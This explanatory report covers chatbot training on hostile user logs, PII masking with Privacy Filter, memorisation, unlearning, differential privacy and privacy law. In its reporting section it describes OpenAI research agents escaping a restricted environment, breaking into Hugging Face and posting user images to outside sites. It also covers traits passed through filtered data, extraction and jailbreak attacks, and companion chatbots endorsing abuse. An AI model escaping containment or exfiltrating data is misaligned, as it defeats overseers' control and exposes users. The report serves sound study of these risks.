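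The material also differs, because people on 4chan mostly insult other people, while directed hostility is aimed at the chatbot. In pretraining, a model learns to write every word of the text, including the abuse, but a developer fine-tuning an assistant on conversations can exclude the user's words from what the model learns to write.

The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The studies are good evidence that toxic text doesn't always make a model worse, but they don't show how many hostile conversations a developer should keep.

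### Keeping the insult and correcting the answer

Instead of deleting a hostile conversation or training on it unchanged, a developer can keep the user's message and replace or regrade the chatbot's answer. This works because training can treat the two sides differently. In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer can calculate the error only on the answer:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

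Here x is the conversation so far, including the insult, y_t is the next token of the answer, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before it. Training reduces L by making the answer more likely, and uses the insult only as context.

Suppose a chatbot converts a recipe and states that a cup of flour weighs 250 grams. The user writes, "You moron, it's about half that." The user is right, and what the developer should do depends on how the chatbot replied:

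| Chatbot's reply | Use of the log |
|---|---|
| Corrects the weight and the rest of the recipe | Keep the reply as a target |
| Apologises but repeats the mistake | Replace the reply with a correct one |
| Corrects the weight but insults the user | Remove the insult, and use the two versions as a preference pair |
| Refuses to continue because of the word "moron" | Decide whether that is acceptable, then keep or replace the reply |

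Regrading changes a reply's score but not its text. If an angry user gave a thumbs-down to a valid refusal, the developer can correct the rating, as Peng and colleagues did for their reward model.

The insecure-code experiments indirectly support keeping the message, because they show that the same answer can teach a model different things depending on the request before it. A model also can't learn to handle insults from training data that contains none. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* cites the projects Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (2021) and ProsocialDialog (2022) as evidence that safe conversation requires answers that fit the context, and that filtering out isolated toxic messages is not enough.

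However, none of the experiments described here compared a model trained on hostile logs with corrected answers to one trained without those logs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Replacement answers also carry a risk, because another language model usually writes them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A polite replacement answer may likewise pass on faults that a content filter can't detect, so a developer has to check the model that writes the replacements as well as its answers.

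### How companion chatbots answered abuse

Conversations with companion chatbots show what could happen if a developer screened only the user's messages. *Illusions of Intimacy* examined more than 30,000 that people posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to find harmful messages and GPT-4.1 to sort the chatbots' replies into five types, including playing along, retaliating and politely refusing.

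The chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing messages and 60% to 70% of sexual or violent ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. When one user joked about laughing at minorities, the chatbot answered, "I totally agree." Another chatbot shouted back when a user insulted it. Training a model to imitate either reply would teach it bad behaviour, even if the developer deleted the user's words.

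A reply can also be dangerous when the user is not hostile. One user told a chatbot about a plan to attempt suicide that night, and it replied, "Goodbye." A screen for hostile users might let that conversation through, although developers should never train a model to give that reply.

The percentages are rough. People tend to post their strangest or most shocking conversations, so the collection doesn't represent ordinary use. GPT-4.1's labels matched human judgement in only 61.3% of a sample of 100 replies. Playing along may also be appropriate in some role-play.

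Even so, the study shows why a developer can't assume a chatbot's reply is good. If 45% of the replies to 1,000 harassing messages played along, keeping every log would add 450 such replies to the training set, while deleting every log would discard the other 550. The developer could separate them by judging each reply, although the 61.3% agreement suggests that the judge would need careful testing first.

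### No common standard for a good answer

A developer who wants to correct a chatbot's answers to abuse has to decide what a good answer looks like. Current models differ widely in how they respond. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* tested eight of them in July 2026 on harmless coding, factual, planning and writing tasks. In each conversation, the user began politely and became steadily more hostile over five messages. The researchers ran 48 conversations per model, half in English and half in Chinese, and three language-model judges labelled the answers.

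The table shows how the models answered the fifth message. "Ended the task" means the model stated unconditionally that it would not continue. "Stepped back" means it paused or withdrew in some other way, for example until the insults stopped. One answer can count in several columns.

| Model | Ended the task | Stepped back | Offered further help | Did some task-related work | Objected to the tone |
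|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |

Both Claude models always offered further help but rarely did any work in the same answer. Grok 4.5 usually kept working while objecting to the insults. GPT-5.5 never ended the task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, ended it in almost a third of cases.

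The results show how the models behaved, which may not be what their developers intended, but they suggest that the industry has not agreed on how models should respond to abuse. A developer who uses one of these models to write replacement answers will pass on its way of handling abuse, perhaps without having chosen it. For instance, if the replacements always offer to help later, the trained model may learn to stop working whenever an angry user points out a mistake.

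Across all eight models, none of the 384 answers to the third message ended the task, but 62 of the 384 answers to the fifth did. This matters for screening because a judge given only the last exchange has no information about how much abuse came before it, and may grade a considered decision to end the task as an unnecessary refusal.

The judges in this test had the same limitation, because they read one message and one answer at a time. They could tell whether an answer contained work on a task but not whether the work was correct. Their labels also matched human labels better for outright endings (F1 score of 0.84) than for softer withdrawals (0.64 to 0.68).

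### Letting a model end an abusive chat

Anthropic has given some models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat interfaces (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

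Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its research into potential AI welfare, meaning whether things could go well or badly for AI systems. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers the feature an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic observed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what it called "apparent distress" when users persistently sought harmful content. It also considers the feature relevant to alignment and safeguards. These reasons don't depend on whether hostile conversations make poor training data.

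After a chat is closed, the user can't send new messages in it, but can start another one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing can produce several logs of the same dispute that share an opening but end differently. A developer that treated these as separate conversations would count the shared part more than once.

Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it trains on chats that Claude has ended. It invites users to rate an ending that surprises them, and a rating would make the conversation available for training.

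## How well can personal information be removed from conversations that are kept?

A developer can protect the people in its logs by separating each conversation from the user's account, masking personal details in the text, limiting who can open what remains, and eventually deleting it. Software finds most email addresses and names, but it is much worse at recognising when the details of a story identify the person telling it. Nobody has an inexpensive, reliable way to remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

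### Separating a conversation from its account

A stored conversation usually comes with an account number, an email address and the time of each message. Anthropic and OpenAI both de-link conversations before training, which means they remove the fields that identify the account.

Some de-linked collections replace the account with a random code that keeps each person's conversations together. Grouping conversations this way makes people much easier to identify. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days Barbaro and Zeller, two New York Times reporters, had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and other people with her surname.

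Without a code linking a user's chats, someone who obtains five of them may not realise that the same person wrote them. But one long chat can contain as many clues to the user's identity as months of searches, and the user may have typed their own name into it.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

OpenAI masks personal details with a tool called Privacy Filter. In April 2026 the company released a version that anyone can download. A model card describes how this version works and where it fails (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI uses a separately fine-tuned version internally, so the published scores are only a guide to how well the company masks personal details in ChatGPT logs.

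Privacy Filter labels every token of a text in a single pass, whereas a chatbot writes one token at a time. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop. For each token, it estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means "not personal". Each of the other 32 gives one of eight categories of personal information and marks the token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of a personal detail.

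Choosing the most likely label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. Suppose the model gives "Ben" a 50% chance of being a complete name and a 45% chance of beginning one, and gives "Morgan" an 80% chance of ending a name and a 15% chance of being a complete one. The most likely labels would be a complete name followed by an ending with no beginning. A step called Viterbi decoding avoids this by choosing the highest-scoring valid sequence. Without the adjustable weights that OpenAI adds, "beginning, end" scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, and two complete names score 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075. The filter therefore masks "Ben Morgan" as one name.

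A developer can adjust those weights to make the filter mask more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

### The eight categories and the importance of clues

OpenAI tested how far the filter depends on clues in the surrounding text. It generated artificial English examples in which a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came just before the detail, and others that contained only the detail. The table shows the share of personal details that the filter found:

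| Category | What it covers | Recall with a clue before the detail | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Names and usernames of private people | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Email | Personal email addresses | 100% | 96.2% |
| Phone | Private phone numbers | 91.9% | 31.8% |
| Address | Specific private locations | 41.4% | 21.4% |
| Date | Birth dates and other identifying dates | 89.4% | 22.0% |
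| Account number | Bank, card and other account numbers | 100% | 79.7% |
| Web address | Private links and internet addresses | 94.2% | 83.5% |
| Secret | Passwords and access keys | 70.8% | 36.1% |

An email address is recognizable by its form, but a row of digits could be a phone number, a price code or a measurement. Recall was poor for physical addresses even with a clue. Overall recall was 86.3% with a clue before the detail, 70.5% with the clue after it and 58.4% without one. Elsewhere, the model card reports 95.6% recall on what appears to be the same English set with the clue first, and does not explain the difference.

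The filter also masks information that identifies nobody. In OpenAI's own example, a planning email, it replaces a product's launch date with the marker for a private date. A chatbot trained on the masked email would not get a date needed to understand the plan.

### What a recall of 98% leaves behind

The filter's main scores come from PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in which personally identifiable information (PII) is labelled. The filter flagged 98.0% of the tokens labelled as PII (recall), and 94.0% of the tokens it flagged were PII (precision), for an F1 score of 96.0%.

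OpenAI then checked the filter's false alarms, because some looked like real personal details that the collection had left unlabeled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the decisions they checked. Excluding those cases raised precision to 96.8% and F1 to 97.4%. OpenAI ran the same check on details the filter had apparently missed, but reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not change those labels. Neither check covered details that both the filter and the original labels had missed, so true recall could be lower.

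Even 98% leaves a good deal behind. If a filter missed 2% of details at random and a conversation contained ten of them, the chance of masking all ten would be:

$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

About 18% of such conversations would keep at least one personal detail. In 100,000 of them, that is roughly 18,000.

Scores fell on less familiar text. On a collection of artificial medical and legal questions, the filter found 79.5% of the personal tokens, with a precision of 41.4%. Precision was low partly because the collection counts only the details of the person asking, not those of anyone else mentioned. After fine-tuning on 10% of the collection's training examples, precision and recall both rose to about 96%. A developer could therefore improve the filter considerably by fine-tuning it on labelled samples of its own chats, but someone would have to read private conversations to label them.

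The filter caught 96.5% of the passwords and keys in program code (recall), and 75% of the strings it flagged as passwords or keys were real ones (precision). It would probably catch a database password that a user pasted along with a faulty script, but it would also mask harmless strings, such as sample passwords.

Personal details are harder to find when users write them in unusual ways. In OpenAI's tests, the filter's recall was 63% when details were split up by odd spaces and 67% when digits were spelled out as words. The filter also did poorly when a user said that "marigold" would mean an account number and gave the number much later. On one set of artificial texts, its recall ranged from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa. According to the model card, the filter may miss names that were rare in its training data, so people with such names may get less protection.

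OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends using it as one layer among several, with human review for sensitive material. A developer can change its categories only by fine-tuning it again, not by giving it new instructions.

### When the story identifies the writer

Even a filter that found every name could leave the writer easy to identify. Suppose a user sends this message:

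"You useless thing, I've asked three times. I'm Carla Reyes. I was the only woman coaching at the ice rink whose roof came down during the junior final, and my old manager Tom Hale now tells everyone I signed the safety report. Write the letter PROPERLY."

After masking, it reads:

"You useless thing, I've asked three times. I'm [PRIVATE_PERSON]. I was the only woman coaching at the ice rink whose roof came down during the junior final, and my old manager [PRIVATE_PERSON] now tells everyone I signed the safety report. Write the letter PROPERLY."

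The filter has worked as designed, because none of its eight categories covers an occupation or an accident. Yet a reader could identify the rink from a news report about the roof, then find the coach on the rink's old staff page, along with the manager, who may never have used the chatbot. OpenAI trained the filter to leave context in place when it isn't strongly linked to a person, because a model needs context to learn anything from the text. Angry messages may be especially revealing if people explain at length why a task matters and who has wronged them, though that is a guess.

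In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tested this kind of re-identification on conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with professionals, after removing identifying details. Li took 24 interviews in which scientists described their research and used ordinary language models with web search to look for matching publications. The models linked six interviews to specific papers, which in some cases identified the scientist. Published research is easier to search for than most people's private lives, so the rate for ordinary chats is probably lower.

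An attacker may learn a lot about someone without finding their name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models posts by real Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right for up to 85% of the traits. The models also picked up clues that commercial anonymisation tools had left in the text.

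*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation conversations and 16% of the code-editing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. In both kinds of conversation, people paste in documents without much thought about who appears in them. Users also described their sexual preferences and drug habits in detail, which a filter that looks for names and numbers does not remove.

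A developer could have a language model rewrite such messages in general terms. The invented complaint might become "A sports coach wants a letter answering a former manager who blames her for an accident." This hides far more than masking, and the request remains usable. But rewriting takes more computation, may misstate what the user wanted, and removes the angry wording that a safety classifier would need.

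### The leak of 53 images

Access limits matter because masking is imperfect. These limits usually apply to staff, but AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) can also handle training data. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had leaked some training data.

OpenAI found the leak while reviewing what its agents had done online. It had begun the review after agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in in July. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that resorted to unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

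On 25 September OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The vast majority of the data did not come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The images did not appear in public listings, but anyone with the link to an unlisted image can usually view it.

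Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, wrote that the images came from users who "had not opted out" of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) said the same users had agreed. ChatGPT allows training by default, so some of them may never have made a choice.

*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI removes account details before training and then uses a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said it therefore could not link the leaked images back to accounts. That protects users if a stranger finds an image, but it also prevents OpenAI from using its account records to notify the people affected.

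The published Privacy Filter works only on text. None of the news reports explains whether OpenAI had used another tool to hide faces, documents or number plates in the images. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data might still contain personal details, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

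OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them, and it did not name the hosting sites. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reported that it was unclear whether the leak was part of the Hugging Face incident. It was also unclear whether 53 was the number of images or of users, who might each have uploaded several. OpenAI did not immediately tell the news agency AFP whether sensitive information had leaked.

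OpenAI called the episode "not an appropriate use of this data". By 28 September it had removed most of the images with help from hosting providers and was still trying to remove the rest. It said the leak happened before it introduced safeguards following the Hugging Face break-in, and that it had since added monitoring and begun testing whether its systems could stop data from leaving. It expected the wider review to take months, so the count of 53 could rise.

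De-linking and masking could not have prevented this leak, because they alter the data without restricting where an agent can send it. A developer could block agents that handle users' data from accessing the open internet, or give them artificial images when a task doesn't need real ones.

### Screening means reading

Software that searches for threats or sabotage has to score every message, including those in the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The intrusion is smaller if the software immediately discards the scores of harmless messages, and larger if a false alarm leads to longer storage or human review.

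How many conversations staff read depends on the screens used first. In the earlier example of a million conversations, staff who read everything the first screen flagged would read 49,500 harmless conversations. Adding a second, independent screen would cut that to 2,475, but the two screens together would miss more hostile conversations than the first alone.

Masking personal information before staff read a conversation would reduce the kind of exposure that Meta's contract workers reported, but the Privacy Filter model card warns that excessive masking can remove context needed for review. For example, "I'm going to hurt [PRIVATE_PERSON]" could refer to a neighbour or to a character in a story, and the missing name might show which. A developer could show reviewers the masked passage first and record a reason whenever one needs to see the original.

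Privacy Filter runs on a personal computer, so users such as firms can also remove names from a document before sending it to a chatbot company. This works only for requests that don't depend on the names, such as shortening a report.

### Checking a user's record before removing the name

De-linking conflicts with finding saboteurs, because user-level filtering needs each person's messages together. Two arrangements would ease this conflict, but both are inferences from how the methods work, not documented practice at any company.

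A developer could calculate how reliable a user's ratings are while the conversations are still linked to the user's account, attach the score to each conversation, and then remove the account details. The developer should store the score as a rough band, such as "low", "medium" or "high", because an exact score such as 0.5537 might belong to only one user and so link that user's conversations together again.

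The other option is a temporary pseudonym. For each batch of training data, the developer turns every account number into a code with a secret key:

$$\text{code}=H(\text{key},\ \text{account number})$$

H is a function that always gives the same code for the same inputs but is impractical to reverse without the key. All of a user's messages in the batch share a code, so filters can compare them. When the filtering ends, the developer deletes the codes and the key, and the next batch uses a new key. Until the codes are deleted, anyone who obtains the batch can combine clues from a user's conversations, as the reporters did with the AOL searches. Scoring first avoids that risk, but the developer can't repeat the analysis later with a better filter.

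With either method, once the link between an account and its conversations is gone, a developer that discovers the account belonged to a saboteur can't easily find its other examples in the training set. It also can't easily find a user's examples if they ask for their training data back.

### Can a model repeat what it was trained on?

A model can reveal personal details even if nobody gains access to the logs, because it may reproduce passages from its training data, which is called memorisation. Anthropic explains that models don't store text like a database and can't look up the original data after training. Memorisation is still possible because training can adjust a model's parameters so that it produces a particular passage word for word.

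*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reproduce text from its training data. When the researchers asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including people's contact details. They confirmed the matches by searching a large collection of web text, so the study shows that ChatGPT had memorised web pages, not that it had memorised users' conversations.

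More recent commercial models can still reproduce text from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce almost all of a Harry Potter novel. A famous book is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of the text that precedes the passage.

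Models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data, so they are less likely to reproduce most private chats, which occur once. This is also why OpenAI lists removing duplicates among its privacy measures, along with later training that makes a model less likely to repeat its data. But some personal details recur. If a user pastes emails into 200 conversations, the same signature with a phone number may appear in every one. A tool that compares whole conversations would keep all 200 because the rest of the text differs, so the signature has to be masked.

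### Taking a conversation back after training

Deleting a stored conversation is straightforward while it is still linked to an account, but removing its influence from a trained model is harder. Anthropic accepts requests to delete personal data but warns that users' rights over training data are limited and that acting on such requests is complex. OpenAI lets people ask it to remove verifiable personal data from a model's outputs. This can stop ChatGPT from stating someone's address, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model's parameters contain.

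The only certain way to remove a conversation's influence from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a record, it retrains only the model that used the part containing it. With 20 equal parts, it repeats about a twentieth of the training or less. The method suits collections of small models better than one large chatbot. The developer also has to know which part holds the user's data, and de-linking may have made that impossible.

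Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can be reversed by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization and 83% afterwards. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them mostly undid the changes.

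Users therefore have much more control before a training run than after it. If developers waited some weeks before training on a new conversation, people would have time to delete a message they regret sending in anger.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy tries to limit what a model can learn from any one person in the first place, so that removing their data afterwards would make little difference. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

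$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if a model trained without a conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a certain sentence, training on the conversation too could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ.

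Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) gave the standard way to train a model like this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient (g), a list of numbers that indicates how to change the parameters. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise and averages over the B examples in the batch:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

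If the limit C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1 and one of length 0.4 is unchanged. The limit stops an unusual conversation from changing the model much, and the noise, which grows with C, hides the change that remains. Patterns shared by thousands of conversations still affect the model, because their gradients add up while the noise largely cancels out.

Training a whole model this way makes it much less accurate. Google did so with *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model was only about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the privacy method may not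 account for the whole gap.

Fine-tuning is closer to what a developer does with conversation logs, and the loss there can be much smaller. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 87.8% accurate with differential privacy and 90.2% accurate without it. However, their ε was 6.7, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 800. Judging sentence pairs is also simpler than writing good answers.

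The loss of accuracy can be larger than average for some people. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few training examples. A chatbot trained this way might learn little from complaints in a rare language or about an unusual kind of task.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma's guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens, and a user may write many of those. If ε is 2 for one conversation, the general guarantee for a user with ten conversations has an ε of 20, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of nearly 500 million and so provides almost no assurance. A developer can instead protect whole users by limiting each person's combined influence. That would also limit how much a single saboteur could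 change the model, but the training software would again need a record of which conversations came from the same account.

Differential privacy does not protect the stored logs. Reviewers can still read them and agents can still copy them. Even a perfect privacy guarantee for the model would not have kept the 53 images off the internet.

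## When may a developer lawfully keep conversations and train on them?

The rules depend mainly on where the user lives. The European Union requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, including screening. American federal law mostly holds companies to their promises, with stricter rules for young children's data. Chinese law relies more on consent.

### The European test for training without consent

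The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any conversation that can identify a person, which may include conversations where a filter has masked the names. Consent under the GDPR requires an active choice, so a setting that allows training until the user turns it off doesn't count as consent. A developer with such a setting usually has to rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons pass a three-part test.

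The main guidance on how the test applies to AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The test works as follows:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users, detecting fraud and improving threat detection.
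2. The company must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest.

The second step reinforces the GDPR's rule of data minimisation, under which a company may use only the personal data it needs. In the earlier example of a user who pasted a faulty program, a model can learn from the complaint about the scrambled names without the user's email address or password. A developer that could easily remove those details would struggle to show that it needed them.

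The third step depends partly on what users reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users expect it. It also cites a 2023 ruling against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But the court doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, given how extensive and unexpected Meta's processing was, particularly if the user was a child.

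Developers can strengthen their legal position with extra safeguards. The EDPB suggests masking personal details, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. But regulators have to judge each case separately, so the EDPB's opinion doesn't give any developer general permission to train on chats.

### Objections, deletion and sensitive details

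When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An unconditional opt-out is stronger because the user doesn't have to give a reason and the company can't refuse.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it, or when they object to its use and the company has no overriding grounds to continue. The company may keep what it needs for legal claims or to meet a duty under EU or national law.

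Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, have extra protection. A developer that relies on legitimate interest also needs a specific exception to use them, such as the person's explicit consent. An angry complaint like "I told you I'm diabetic, so why is there syrup in every recipe?" is a useful correction, but it contains health data.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete data and, in some cases, the model. Even after unlawful training, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

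### The Digital Omnibus is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a proposed Article 88c on when companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The proposed safeguards included an unconditional right to object.

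The member states opposed adding the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that included a revised version, Article 88 bis.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the revised article would expressly allow AI developers to rely on legitimate interest without asking for consent. Developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The ordinary right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

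The member states' text also has a narrow exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would cover a developer whose filter had missed a user's diagnosis, but not one that had deliberately collected medical conversations.

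The privacy group noyb interprets the text very differently. Its October 2026 statement, *AI*, argues that companies could automatically assume that their interests prevail and could train on chats people wrote decades ago. KIberblick's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, because weighing the two sides' interests is part of the legitimate interest ground itself. But noyb is right that the new article's reference to Article 21 adds little, since the right to object would apply without it.

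None of this had become law by December 2026. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament expected to reach one in February. Its political groups were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

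### American law and companies' promises

American federal law doesn't generally require a company to have a legal ground before it trains on conversations. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises, so a company that promises little has fewer promises the FTC could accuse it of breaking.

In 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them, and had misled users about face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos.

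Companies can change their promises about user data, but the FTC warned in February 2024 that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through a hidden, retroactive change to the terms. Anthropic's 2025 change looks safer by this standard because the company asked existing users whether to allow training and included only new chats and old ones that users resumed.

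California's privacy law lets residents ask a company to delete their data. The company may keep data it reasonably needs for security and integrity, which includes resisting malicious or illegal actions and protecting people's physical safety.

Children under 13 have more protection under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Services aimed at children, and companies that know a user is under 13, generally need a parent's consent to collect a child's personal information. The FTC's amended rule bans indefinite retention and requires a written retention policy. Companies have had to follow most of the amended rule since April 2026. A company also needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI.

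In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and had not fully carried out parents' deletion requests. An FTC official said the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) did not let companies keep children's data forever to train algorithms. COPPA doesn't cover users aged 13 to 17, and at least some large developers appeared to train on their chats.

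### Consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no general legitimate interest ground. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require consent or another lawful ground when training data contain personal information. They also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, providers should give users an easy way to turn off training on their inputs, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

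In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for humanlike interactive services, such as companion chatbots, which imitate a person's character and way of communicating and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider could not train on interaction data or sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, unless another law allowed it. The provider would have to ask about training specifically, and accepting the general terms of service would not be enough.

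The draft would also let users delete their chat histories and let guardians ask for children's chats to be deleted. The final rules may differ.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A lawsuit can override a developer's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written. They argued that users who had made ChatGPT reproduce articles might delete the evidence.

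On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and many API customers. It did not cover the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT or API customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store those customers' data in the same way.

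OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. For European users, the order also conflicted with the GDPR, because the regulation's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, not those imposed by an American court.

In October Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, including chats that users had deleted while the duty applied, and the news organisations could ask it to preserve more from certain accounts.

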